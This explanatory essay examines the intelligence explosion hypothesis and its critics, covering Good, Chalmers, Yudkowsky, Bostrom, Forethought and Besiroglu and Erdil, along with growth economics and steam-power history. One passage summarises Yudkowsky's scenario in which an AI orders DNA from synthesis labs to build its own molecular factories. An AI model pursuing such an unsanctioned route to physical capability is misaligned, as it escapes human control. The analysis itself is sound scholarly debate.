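# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and the case that it misdescribes AI-driven growth

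## What does the intelligence explosion hypothesis claim?

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI), once it can do the work of improving AI, will set off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence to far beyond human ability. The statistician I. J. Good wrote its best-known version in 1965. Philosophers, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have since developed the idea, often under the name "the singularity", and it is now a standard reference point in debates about AI risk. Many critics doubt that machine intelligence would grow this way. Others expect AI to speed up growth a great deal but object to the name because it singles out intelligence, when faster growth would also need many other inputs, such as chips, data, factories, electricity and institutions able to put inventions to use.

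The hypothesis centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Writers use the term both when AI systems do part of the work while people still choose the research goals and check the results, and when machines do all of it.

### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, started from a definition: an ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument that follows takes up a few lines. In steps, it runs like this:

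1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being in every intellectual activity (by definition).
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

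Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute. The definition of the machine includes design, so anyone who grants that it could exist has already granted that it would be better than people at design. Step 4 concerns a series of machines and how quickly they arrive, which the earlier steps do not cover. For an explosion to follow, each machine must be able to design one better than itself, the improvements must not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next, and the time between generations must not lengthen. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not argue for these conditions in that passage, and the abstract of his paper stops at step 3.

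Good (1959) gave an earlier and blunter version in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that once a machine is good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" will clearly occur, that machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and that people will no longer need to work. The hypothesis therefore combined a claim about machines improving machines with a claim about the whole economy from the start.

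### What later writers added

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, added the claim that the explosion would be sudden. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted a runaway, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", that would probably outpace every earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who set it off. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued for the speed of the change by analogy with evolution. Humans can imagine the results of an action before they take it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would outpace humans by a comparable margin. The analogy gives a reason to expect a large change but no way to calculate its pace. Vinge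 also wrote that, if he was wrong, growth in hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design.

Good wrote that the machine would be the "last invention" humans needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. Vinge quoted both passages, but most retellings leave them out.

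In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as explicit premises that a critic could deny. He distinguished AI (at least as intelligent as an average person), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent person) and AI++ (about as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse). His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead soon after to AI+, and that AI+ will lead soon after to AI++, unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way. The move from AI+ to AI++ repeats Good's step 4. It assumes what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

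Chalmers thought this thesis was the most promising one for opponents to attack, and he showed how it might fail. Suppose that a 10% gain in intelligence produces only a 5% gain in the next generation, which produces a 2.5% gain in the one after, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than its maker, but the gains compound to only about 21%, however many generations follow. AI could therefore keep improving AI forever without an explosion. Chalmers noted that the thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

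Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, turned the same condition into a threshold in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He borrowed a number, *k*, from nuclear physics, while warning that he intended no argument by analogy. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The counterpart in AI is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning the extra problem-solving ability that an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

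Yudkowsky sketched a case on each side of the threshold and one just above it:

- With *k* below 1 there is a "fizzle". Many problems in computer science demand exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI that invests an amount of work *w* might get back only log(*w*). If *w* is a million, the natural logarithm is about 14, and reinvesting 14 on top of a million changes almost nothing.
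- With *k* slightly above 1 there is "combustion". AI systems join a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially and gradually raise its rate of growth. Yudkowsky attributed this view to the economist Robin Hanson, with the caveat that Hanson had not confirmed it. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated the question online in late 2008.
- With *k* well above 1 there is an explosion. An AI rewrites its own software or obtains far more hardware, and does so again before anyone has had to build a new chip factory.

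In Yudkowsky's physics example, the speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on *k*. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the further decay of fission products. If *k* had reached 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky leaned towards an explosion in AI, partly because human evolution does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each gain in brainpower. But he treated the value of *k* in AI as an open problem and wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI.

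### Speeds, and the mathematics of growth

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff and distinguished three speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The philosopher David Thorstad writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely.

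Bostrom's model is a single equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* rises equals the effort that goes into improving it (he called this optimisation power, *O*) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance, *R*):

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

The equation is close to a definition, so its predictions depend on how *O* and *R* change as *I* rises. Suppose that the AI does the improving, so that *O* grows in proportion to *I*. If the difficulty *R* also grows in proportion to *I*, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If difficulty stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *aI* for some constant *a*, which is exponential growth. If difficulty falls in proportion to 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *aI*², which is called hyperbolic growth. The solution is *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *aI*₀*t*), where *I*₀ is the starting level. In this model, intelligence becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*aI*₀),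 when the denominator reaches zero.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time is also constant. In superexponential growth the rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is one extreme form of superexponential growth. All cases in the table start with a doubling time of two years, and the table shows how many years a quantity takes to reach each size.

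| Size relative to the start | Exponential: every doubling takes 2 years | Superexponential: each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Superexponential: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 times | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 8 times | 6.0 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| 32 times | 10.0 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| 1,024 times | 20.0 | 13.0 | just under 4 |

The right-hand column matches a sketch that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and Chalmers quotes. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' working time. The researchers are AI programs running on those computers, so each doubling halves the calendar time to the next. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since a mind can become faster without becoming more intelligent. He also notes that physical limits would stop either process short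 of infinity. The middle column shows that a mild superexponential is hard to tell from an exponential over its first few doublings, and the available data usually cover no more than that.

The distinction matters because ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to produce an intelligence explosion. Thorstad notes that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. He reports that in Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Growth of this kind would also have to continue through many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and Thorstad gives world population as a case where it did not. Population rose so steeply for much of the twentieth century that one famous model, published in 1960, implied it would be infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a more recent projection that it will level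 off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Four claims under one name

People who speak of an intelligence explosion may mean any of these, or all of them at once:

- AI will help to improve AI.
- The process will feed itself.
- The rise in capability will be sudden.
- The rise in capability will transform the economy.

The claim that AI will help to improve AI is modest. If a coding assistant saves its developers 5% of their working time, the next version arrives perhaps 5% sooner, and human researchers still set the pace. Improvement becomes strongly self-reinforcing only when the AI itself contributes most of it, a point that Bostrom called the crossover.

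A self-feeding process can still be slow. Chalmers allowed "soon after" to mean "within decades" for each of his later steps, and still thought the conclusion interesting. He made speed part of the definition only in his reply to commentators, where he defined a singularity as a "rapid increase" in intelligence.

A sudden rise in one ability also does not automatically raise every other ability. Chalmers restated his argument without the word "intelligence" for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. He argued that the argument needs only some capacity that amplifies itself. Programming ability might be one, because better programmers can write programs that program better still. Other capacities, such as doing science or being happy, would explode only to the extent that they rise with the self-amplifying one, which is a separate question for each capacity. He found the link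 more plausible for science than for happiness. The same doubt applies to producing steel, houses or medical care.

### Three feedback loops

Good wrote of a machine that designs machines, without saying which parts of the work it would take over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) fills this in with three loops, each covering a different part of AI development. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

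The software loop covers the work of researchers and engineers at AI companies on better training algorithms, better or artificially generated training data, and techniques that improve a model after its main training. It can run on existing chips. Its main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improvements after training take much less time.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The same number of factories then produces better chips. Forethought expects this loop to start later because much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice inside companies that do not develop AI, which makes training data hard to get. The tasks are also more varied than in software, and experiments take place in the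 physical world, which makes it harder to give an AI automatic feedback. Once a new design exists, a manufacturer still needs many months to fit it into production and print a large stock of chips.

The chip production loop requires robots that can mine and transport raw materials and build and run chip factories. Robotics has advanced relatively slowly compared with other branches of AI, and a new factory takes years to build.

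The software loop alone could produce a software-only explosion. Adding the chip technology loop could produce what Forethought calls an AI-technology explosion, and all three loops together could produce a full-stack explosion. The table gives Forethought's estimates for each. "Effective compute" combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software that runs on it.

| Type of explosion | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates after full automation | Room for growth in effective compute |
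|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only | Months | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | Many months | About 75% | About 18 orders of magnitude |
| Full-stack | Years | About 90% | About 23 orders of magnitude, using energy captured on Earth |

The table shows a trade-off. Forethought thinks the explosion that could come most suddenly is the least likely to sustain itself, while the one it thinks most likely has to wait for factories to be built. In Yudkowsky's terms, software supplies the prompt neutrons and industry the delayed ones. Forethought describes its percentages as very rough. They depend on whether doubling research input more than doubles the output, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The 90% figure rests largely on the idea that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, provided that raw materials do not run short.

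Forethought finds several sequences plausible. In one, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and the industrial loops take over later. In another, neither software nor chip design accelerates by itself, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and speeds up over the years. Good's vocabulary fits the second case loosely, since the loop now includes mines, building sites and power stations.

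### Explosive growth, complements and substitutes

Economists use "explosive growth" to mean growth of world output about ten times faster than in recent decades, usually 30% a year or more. At 30% a year, output doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Steady growth of 30% a year is exponential, so growth can be explosive in this sense even if its rate stops rising.

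Writers on AI sometimes use economic output to gauge machine intelligence. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says a slow takeoff might show up as economic growth of 10–30% a year. Yudkowsky, by contrast, insisted that the intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic speedup. His example of a speedup without an intelligence explosion was Hanson's 1998 model of an economy in which computers can run emulations, software copies of scanned human brains that can do any skilled work a person can. The world economy in the model doubles in a matter of months, though no mind in it is cleverer than a human being or designs a cleverer successor. Output grows this fast because the owners of computers can add workers as fast as they can add machines.

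Hanson's result depends on how well one input can replace another. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as gas can replace oil in heating a house. They are complements if each is worth little without the other. Ten right shoes make only ten pairs, no matter how many left shoes there are. Most inputs fall between these extremes, and economists measure where with a number called the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes. In Hanson's economy computers substitute for skilled workers, so the supply of skilled labour no longer limits output.

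Complements are also why an intelligence explosion might not produce explosive economic growth. AI systems could become far better at research within a year while the economy still lacked the machinery, materials, permits and trained staff needed to turn discoveries into products. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research and development, so that machines can improve themselves, would speed up an economic transformation but "may not produce it in isolation".

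Believers in a sudden explosion answer that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work around the missing inputs. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI that has used up the easy improvements to its own software works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the products to build its own molecular factories. Each step assumes that thinking can replace equipment, trial and error, or time. If it can replace them only in part, even a brilliant AI may have to wait for laboratory work.

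## Why do some critics call the idea misleading?

An AI that has to wait for laboratories and factories cannot transform an economy by intelligence alone. Two AI forecasters, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, objected to the name "intelligence explosion" for this reason in April 2025. On the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu said the term is not a very useful concept and compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion".

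Both men had worked on forecasts at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, disclosed that he had invested in it. All three therefore stand to gain if people come to see AI mainly as a way of automating jobs, which is a reason to check the argument carefully. However, Patel spent much of the interview defending the intelligence explosion against his guests.

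The horsepower comparison combines four claims, and evidence could support some of them while refuting others:

- The name picks out one cause of a transformation that has many.
- A shortage of good reasoning is not the main thing holding the world back.
- An explosion driven by software alone is unlikely.
- Forecasters should watch the whole economy, and not mainly the ability of the best AI systems.

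Other critics object to the word "intelligence" for a different reason. They doubt that it refers to a single quantity that could explode.

### One cause among many

Besiroglu told Patel that agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities all changed alongside the rise in mechanical power, and that these changes were perhaps equally important. He similarly expects very smart AI systems to be one of many causes of faster growth.

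However, a name does not have to list every cause. "Industrial Revolution" leaves out farming and banking, but few people conclude that neither changed. "Horsepower explosion" would also accurately describe the growth in horsepower. Yudkowsky's thesis is about machine intelligence, and it could be true even if the economy barely grew.

The objection applies more strongly to anyone who uses a rise in intelligence to predict everything else. Even with better drug designs, for instance, it would still take time to enroll patients in trials and manufacture the drugs.

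Besiroglu also distinguished what is necessary from what is important. A civilisation needs food before it can build a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical structure that captures the energy of a star), but growing more food does not help it build one sooner. Erdil compared inputs by their elasticities, estimating that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6% and 1% more capital raises it by about 0.3%. If those elasticities stayed constant, doubling the workforce alone would raise output by about 52% and doubling the stock of machines and buildings alone would raise it by about 23%, so labour matters more but is not enough by itself to double output.

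Erdil likewise argued that research and development is important, but less so than some other inputs. The charge that the name misleads about growth can therefore be tested by measuring whether output responds less to additional intelligence than to the other inputs that have to grow with it.

### Is the world short of good reasoning?

Besiroglu said that the world today is not "totally bottlenecked" by a lack of good reasoning. Growth can accelerate only if other industries develop complementary inventions, supply chains improve, and customers want the products.

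Erdil gave the example of the light bulb, which rests on the simple idea that anything hot enough glows. Edison still had to test many filaments to find one that lasted and gave off more light for its heat. American homes around 1880 had no electricity, so he had few possible customers and had to build power stations and lines as well. Besiroglu added that nobody twenty years ago had a sketch of the 2025 solar panel, which came from two decades of building panels and learning from the results. Erdil argued more generally that people have to go and look, because the real world contains too much detail for anyone to work out by thought.

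Patel tested the claim by asking whether a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would raise growth more than a million average people. Erdil agreed that the effect would be much greater. He therefore accepts that better reasoning is very valuable even in today's economy, so his claim must be the narrower one that better reasoning is not enough.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *You Better Mechanize*, replied that it is "patently absurd" to deny that reasoning is a huge bottleneck. He pointed to an economic crisis that spring, which he blamed on one failure of reasoning, and to the large share of their lives and wealth that people spend on education. Neither example settles much, because a government can make a serious mistake even when good advice is freely available, and schools also teach practical skills and hand out credentials.

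His better argument is that people remove all the other bottlenecks by reasoning. For example, someone has to work out how to improve the supply chain. Horsepower is different, because a steam engine can pump water out of a mine but cannot work out why the pump keeps failing. Yudkowsky had made the same point to the AI researcher François Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his institute, MIRI. He wrote that smart agents deliberately look for ways around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy kept growing and did not run out of wheat in the year 1200.

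Comparing intelligence to horsepower leaves out this difference between them. How much the difference matters depends on how far better thinking can overcome each obstacle. A better theory of materials might have saved Edison most of his filament tests, but somebody would still have had to put up the power lines.

Yudkowsky himself expected large losses of this kind. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster. On that guess, 95% of the extra speed would be lost, but AI would still advance about as far in a week as it otherwise would in a year. Besiroglu's claim therefore holds if it means that reasoning is one scarce input among several, but it does not show that a large increase in reasoning would change little.

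### What they concede about a software-only explosion

Patel objected that AI needs only the skills to do AI research for an explosion to start, not mastery of every job. The resulting systems could then acquire the other skills.

Erdil gave two reasons for doubt: progress in AI software has depended heavily on ever more computing power for experiments, and research takes more skills than people suppose. He described tests from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which a system has to reduce a model's error on a given data set or repair a model after someone has scrambled part of it. These tasks are short and self-contained and have a clear score, whereas a working researcher deals with a huge body of code and vague instructions, and has to decide what is worth trying. A person who does well on the tests is probably a good researcher, because the necessary abilities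 tend to go together in people, but they may not go together in an AI system.

Patel then asked how likely a software-only explosion would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) arrived in 2027. "Quite high," said Besiroglu. AI improves through more computing power and better software. By 2027 there would have been little time to add computing power, so an AGI that early would mean software had improved very quickly. If software improves that easily, it is also more likely to keep improving once AI does the work.

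Neither man expected AGI so soon, and Erdil expected remote work to be fully automated around 2045. But the answer shifts the dispute from whether the concept makes sense to how likely an explosion is. Mowshowitz concluded that the disagreement over an intelligence explosion mostly follows from a disagreement over how far progress depends on more computing power, which is a question of fact. Someone who thinks a software-only explosion is quite likely under stated conditions already accepts it as a meaningful possibility, so their doubts about its probability can't show that the concept is confused.

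### Should forecasters watch the whole economy?

Despite these bottlenecks, Besiroglu and Erdil expect the world economy to grow by 30% a year or more once AI can do most work. Mowshowitz found this combination of views confusing.

The two positions are compatible because they involve different inputs. In a software-only explosion, only software improves quickly, while in the growth that Besiroglu and Erdil expect, almost everything increases together. AI systems add to the workforce, and the larger workforce builds more machines and chips, which run more AI systems. Erdil compared this with China's boom, in which capital grew very quickly but the labour force did not, whereas with AI both would grow.

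Besiroglu told Patel that bottlenecks are real but do not by themselves rule out such growth. To show that they do, a critic would have to name the tasks that stay slow, give their share of the economy and say how badly a shortage of them would hold back everything else. A slow sector that makes up a small part of output still leaves room for a lot of growth elsewhere.

Patel suggested a narrower path. AI systems could build a second Shenzhen (the Chinese manufacturing city) in the desert, a cluster of robot factories that could build more factories while restaurants and shops carried on as before. Erdil called this much more plausible than a software-only explosion. He said the case for a feedback loop gets a lot stronger once hardware grows as well, and stronger still if AI systems also collect more real-world data. This comes close to what Forethought calls a full-stack explosion.

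He doubted that one city would be enough, because the chip industry draws materials from all over the world and today's AI models learned from data that the whole economy put on the internet over some 30 years. But he accepted that the smallest workable loop could be much smaller than the world economy. He expected broad growth because it would be cheaper for AI systems to use existing suppliers, markets and customers than to build everything again in isolation. By his account, then, narrow, self-feeding growth is possible but would be less efficient.

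Besiroglu applied the same thinking to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at practically everything. He expects such systems but finds the concept of little use, because a superintelligent system that was very slow or expensive might change nothing, while cheaper systems with some human-level weaknesses might transform the economy.

That is a good reason to track AI's cost and how widely it is used when studying economic growth. But the ability of the best system still matters for judging whether someone could use AI to break into a power grid, even if economic output has not changed.

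### Is there one quantity that could explode?

A graph of an intelligence explosion plots intelligence against time. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that nobody can draw the intelligence axis without making arbitrary choices. They describe general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To turn that into a single score, someone has to divide the world into tasks and decide how much each one counts. Other choices would be about as reasonable and could give very different scores. They write that intelligence cannot grow exponentially without some linear ordering.

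A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an AI system scores 10 at both coding and running a laboratory. A year later, it scores 1,000 at coding and 20 at running a laboratory.

| Way of combining the two scores | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 510 | 51 times |
| Square root of the product | 10 | 141 | 14 times |
| Lower of the two | 10 | 20 | 2 times |

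The first row looks like an explosion and the last looks like ordinary progress, although the system is the same. All three rows show improvement. If a system gets better at every task, any sensible weighting will show a rise, so it still makes sense to call it more intelligent than before. But the claim of an explosion is about how much more intelligent it has become, which nobody can measure without choosing a scale.

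Thorstad is more generous. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, and focuses on whether it would grow as fast as the hypothesis requires. He asks for a definition only when supporters rely on very large numbers. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent over those 50 years. Anyone who accepts that figure has to explain what kind of intelligence it measures, and why more of it should bring great power or a matching ability to design better AI.

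The choice of scale also affects Thorstad's own evidence. He reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. Those ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much against them. If a program gains 40 rating points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against its original version grow exponentially, by about 26% a year, reaching 10 to 1 after ten years and 100 to 1 after twenty. We therefore can't infer much about an explosion from linear rating gains without knowing which scale matters for designing AI.

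Thorstad also finds a mistake in Chalmers's argument. To show that small gains in intelligence can bring large gains in the next generation of machines, Chalmers compared Turing, who helped to create the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this comparison shows a difference in the ability to design machines, which is not the same as intelligence. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

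Chalmers restates the argument so that it needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, not a scale of general intelligence. Thorstad accepts that the argument can take this form but says the Turing example no longer supports it, because the computers Turing designed had no obvious ability to design anything, and Turing's own ability to design machines may have been far beyond an average person's.

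The restated argument can draw on other evidence, however, because some parts of AI research can be measured in their own units. One example is the cost of running a system at a fixed level of performance, which Besiroglu told Patel had fallen perhaps a hundredfold between OpenAI's first GPT-4 language model and its later version, GPT-4o. A feedback loop could make that cost fall faster and faster, and people could measure the process without agreeing on what intelligence is. The lack of a single scale is therefore an obstacle only to the further claim that a software-only explosion would produce a system vastly better at everything, not to the explosion itself.

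### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

Chollet, who created a widely used software library for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance on average over all possible problems.

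Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI was that the theorem counts every possible problem equally, including those in worlds with no patterns at all. In the actual world the past is a guide to the future, and some methods work across far more of it than others. He illustrated this with rules for predicting a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace learns from experience: after *M* heads and *N* tails, it sets the chance of heads on the next flip at

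(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about two thirds. It almost matches the fixed rule on the 73% coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can learn any other bias too. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every flip correctly. Generality comes in degrees, and Chollet's theorem does not show that people are near the top.

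Chollet's argument that intelligence depends on its surroundings is harder to dismiss. He wrote that a brain works together with a body, tools, other people and a culture, and that most human intelligence lies in civilisation rather than in individual brains. A clever child who grew up alone in the jungle would not become a scientist. On this view, improving only the brain would be like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory, which does not raise the output of the whole line.

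Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs experience but asked how much. Proving that an AI needs some experience does not show that it needs decades of it rather than days. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed what people had learned about the game over centuries. He saw no strong reason why a more general system could not do the same with scientific reasoning.

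Go is a favourable example because a computer can simulate its entire environment. The rules are exact, and a program can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Erdil told Patel that earlier researchers had tried to apply the method to mathematics and other fields, with little success. The language models that later became good at mathematics were first trained on a vast amount of human writing, which fits Chollet's view that much of our intelligence lies in our culture.

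Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all nearly the same design, so the differences between them reveal little about what a very different mind could do. Humans have walked on the Moon, while even the smartest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket. Erdil instead attributed that gap largely to language and culture, which let humans learn from one another while other animals have to rely on their own experience.

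If he is right, the jump from ape to human is weak evidence that a little more brainpower brings enormous gains. But it suggests that gains can also come from sharing knowledge. Patel pointed out that AI systems can copy everything they know to one another exactly, which people cannot do. Mowshowitz added that a culture has to pass on its knowledge through slow speech and writing before each generation dies. Machines that share knowledge so easily could improve a great deal without a better "brain". Sharing only spreads what is already known, though, and new facts about drugs or materials would still have to come from experiments.

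### An explosion in some abilities and not in others

Besiroglu and Erdil also rely on Moravec's paradox, an observation associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find hard, such as chess or multiplying 100-digit numbers, are often easy for computers, while computers struggle with tasks that people find easy, such as picking up a cup. Besiroglu's explanation is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect movement and perception but very little time to work on abstract reasoning. People therefore reason poorly compared with what is possible, and they overrate a machine that reasons well.

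This matters for an intelligence explosion because people treat impressive results in coding and mathematics as a sign of general ability. That sign is fairly reliable for humans, but Besiroglu said it is weaker for AI systems, because in 2025 the model that seemed best at programming contests was not the one that helped most with everyday programming.

Patel argued that the paradox also implies machines should soon learn long-term planning, which is recent in evolutionary terms, since no other animal could do office work. Erdil disagreed that it is recent, because he thinks animals already pursue long-term goals. If AI research is mostly abstract reasoning, the paradox suggests that machines will master it well before they can do a plumber's job. In April 2025 Erdil said that no reasoning model had come up with a mathematical concept of even slight interest to a mathematician. Progress in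 mathematics since then has weakened that evidence, though solving a problem is still a different skill from choosing a fruitful one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that neither an odd failure nor a brilliant result in one field proves whether a system has general intelligence.

Hanson debated this question with Yudkowsky in 2008 and returned to it in a 2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He asks how many dimensions intelligence has. If it consists of a few general tricks for learning, a machine that masters them in mathematics and coding should quickly learn everything else. If it is a large collection of separate skills, developers have to work on each one. Hanson compares the second case to a nation that trains its people mainly in mathematics and hopes to get rich by selling mathematical advice. Students who do well in mathematics tend to learn other hard jobs well, but the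 world does not need enough of that advice to support a country.

Hanson expects the second case. He thinks smarter people mostly have better brain hardware, not better general tricks. Even if AI systems soon improved themselves explosively in mathematics and coding, he expects they would take decades to spread through most of the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. He notes that many people attribute fast progress in those two fields to the ease of checking answers. A computer can test a proof or a program in seconds, while it may take years to learn whether a new way of running a hospital works.

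Hanson's argument allows for a self-feeding loop within AI research, which consists largely of mathematics and code. It concerns how far the gains would extend to other fields. If he is right, a system that has become superhuman at programming will need almost as much new training data as its predecessors to learn accounting or nursing, while Yudkowsky's view implies that it will need far less.

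## Was the Industrial Revolution more than a rise in mechanical power?

Hanson's expectation that AI would take decades to spread and the comparison of an intelligence explosion to a "horsepower explosion" both draw on the history of general-purpose technologies. A general-purpose technology has a lot of room for improvement, has many uses across many industries, and strongly complements other inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. Economic historians have estimated how much each added to growth and when, and these estimates help assess how much of the Industrial Revolution mechanical power can explain.

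### What steam added to British growth

The usual method is growth accounting. Economists multiply the growth of each input by that input's share of national income. Whatever growth remains they call growth in total factor productivity, which covers better technology and better organisation, along with any errors of measurement. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used this version for Britain:

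growth of output = 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labour + growth of total factor productivity

Between 1780 and 1831 British output grew by 1.7% a year. Extra labour accounts for 0.8 percentage points of that and extra capital for 0.6, which leaves 0.3 for productivity.

Crafts isolated steam's contribution by adding the effect of workers having more steam-powered equipment to the effect of steam power becoming cheaper. The second effect can be calculated from the yearly cost of one steam horsepower, which fell from about £7.90 in 1870 to £4.00 in 1910 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in place, this saved about £38 million, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05% a year.

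The table shows his results alongside the amount of power installed. The last four columns give contributions to annual growth in output per worker, in percentage points.

| Period | Steam horsepower at the end | Water horsepower at the end | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
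| 1830–1850 | about 490,000 | no figure | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 9,659,000 (1907) | 178,000 (1907) | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam capacity grew 33-fold between 1760 and 1830 but added almost nothing to growth in those years. Its contribution peaked about a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and more than half of that peak came from railways. Compounded over the full 150 years, the contributions in the last column amount to a rise of about 29% in output per worker.

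Crafts's accounts imply that output per worker grew by roughly 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873, so steam supplied about a third of the growth at its peak, up from about a twentieth in 1800–1830. A third is a lot for one technology, but most of the growth still came from other causes, and Crafts concluded that steam's impact was never large enough to dominate.

Crafts's estimates leave out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other industries without anyone paying for them. He thinks these were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had first developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other forms of power. Spillovers may have been larger afterwards, when better engines and cheaper shipping encouraged industry to concentrate and specialise. Including them would probably increase steam's estimated contribution and shift it even later.

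### What steam had to wait for

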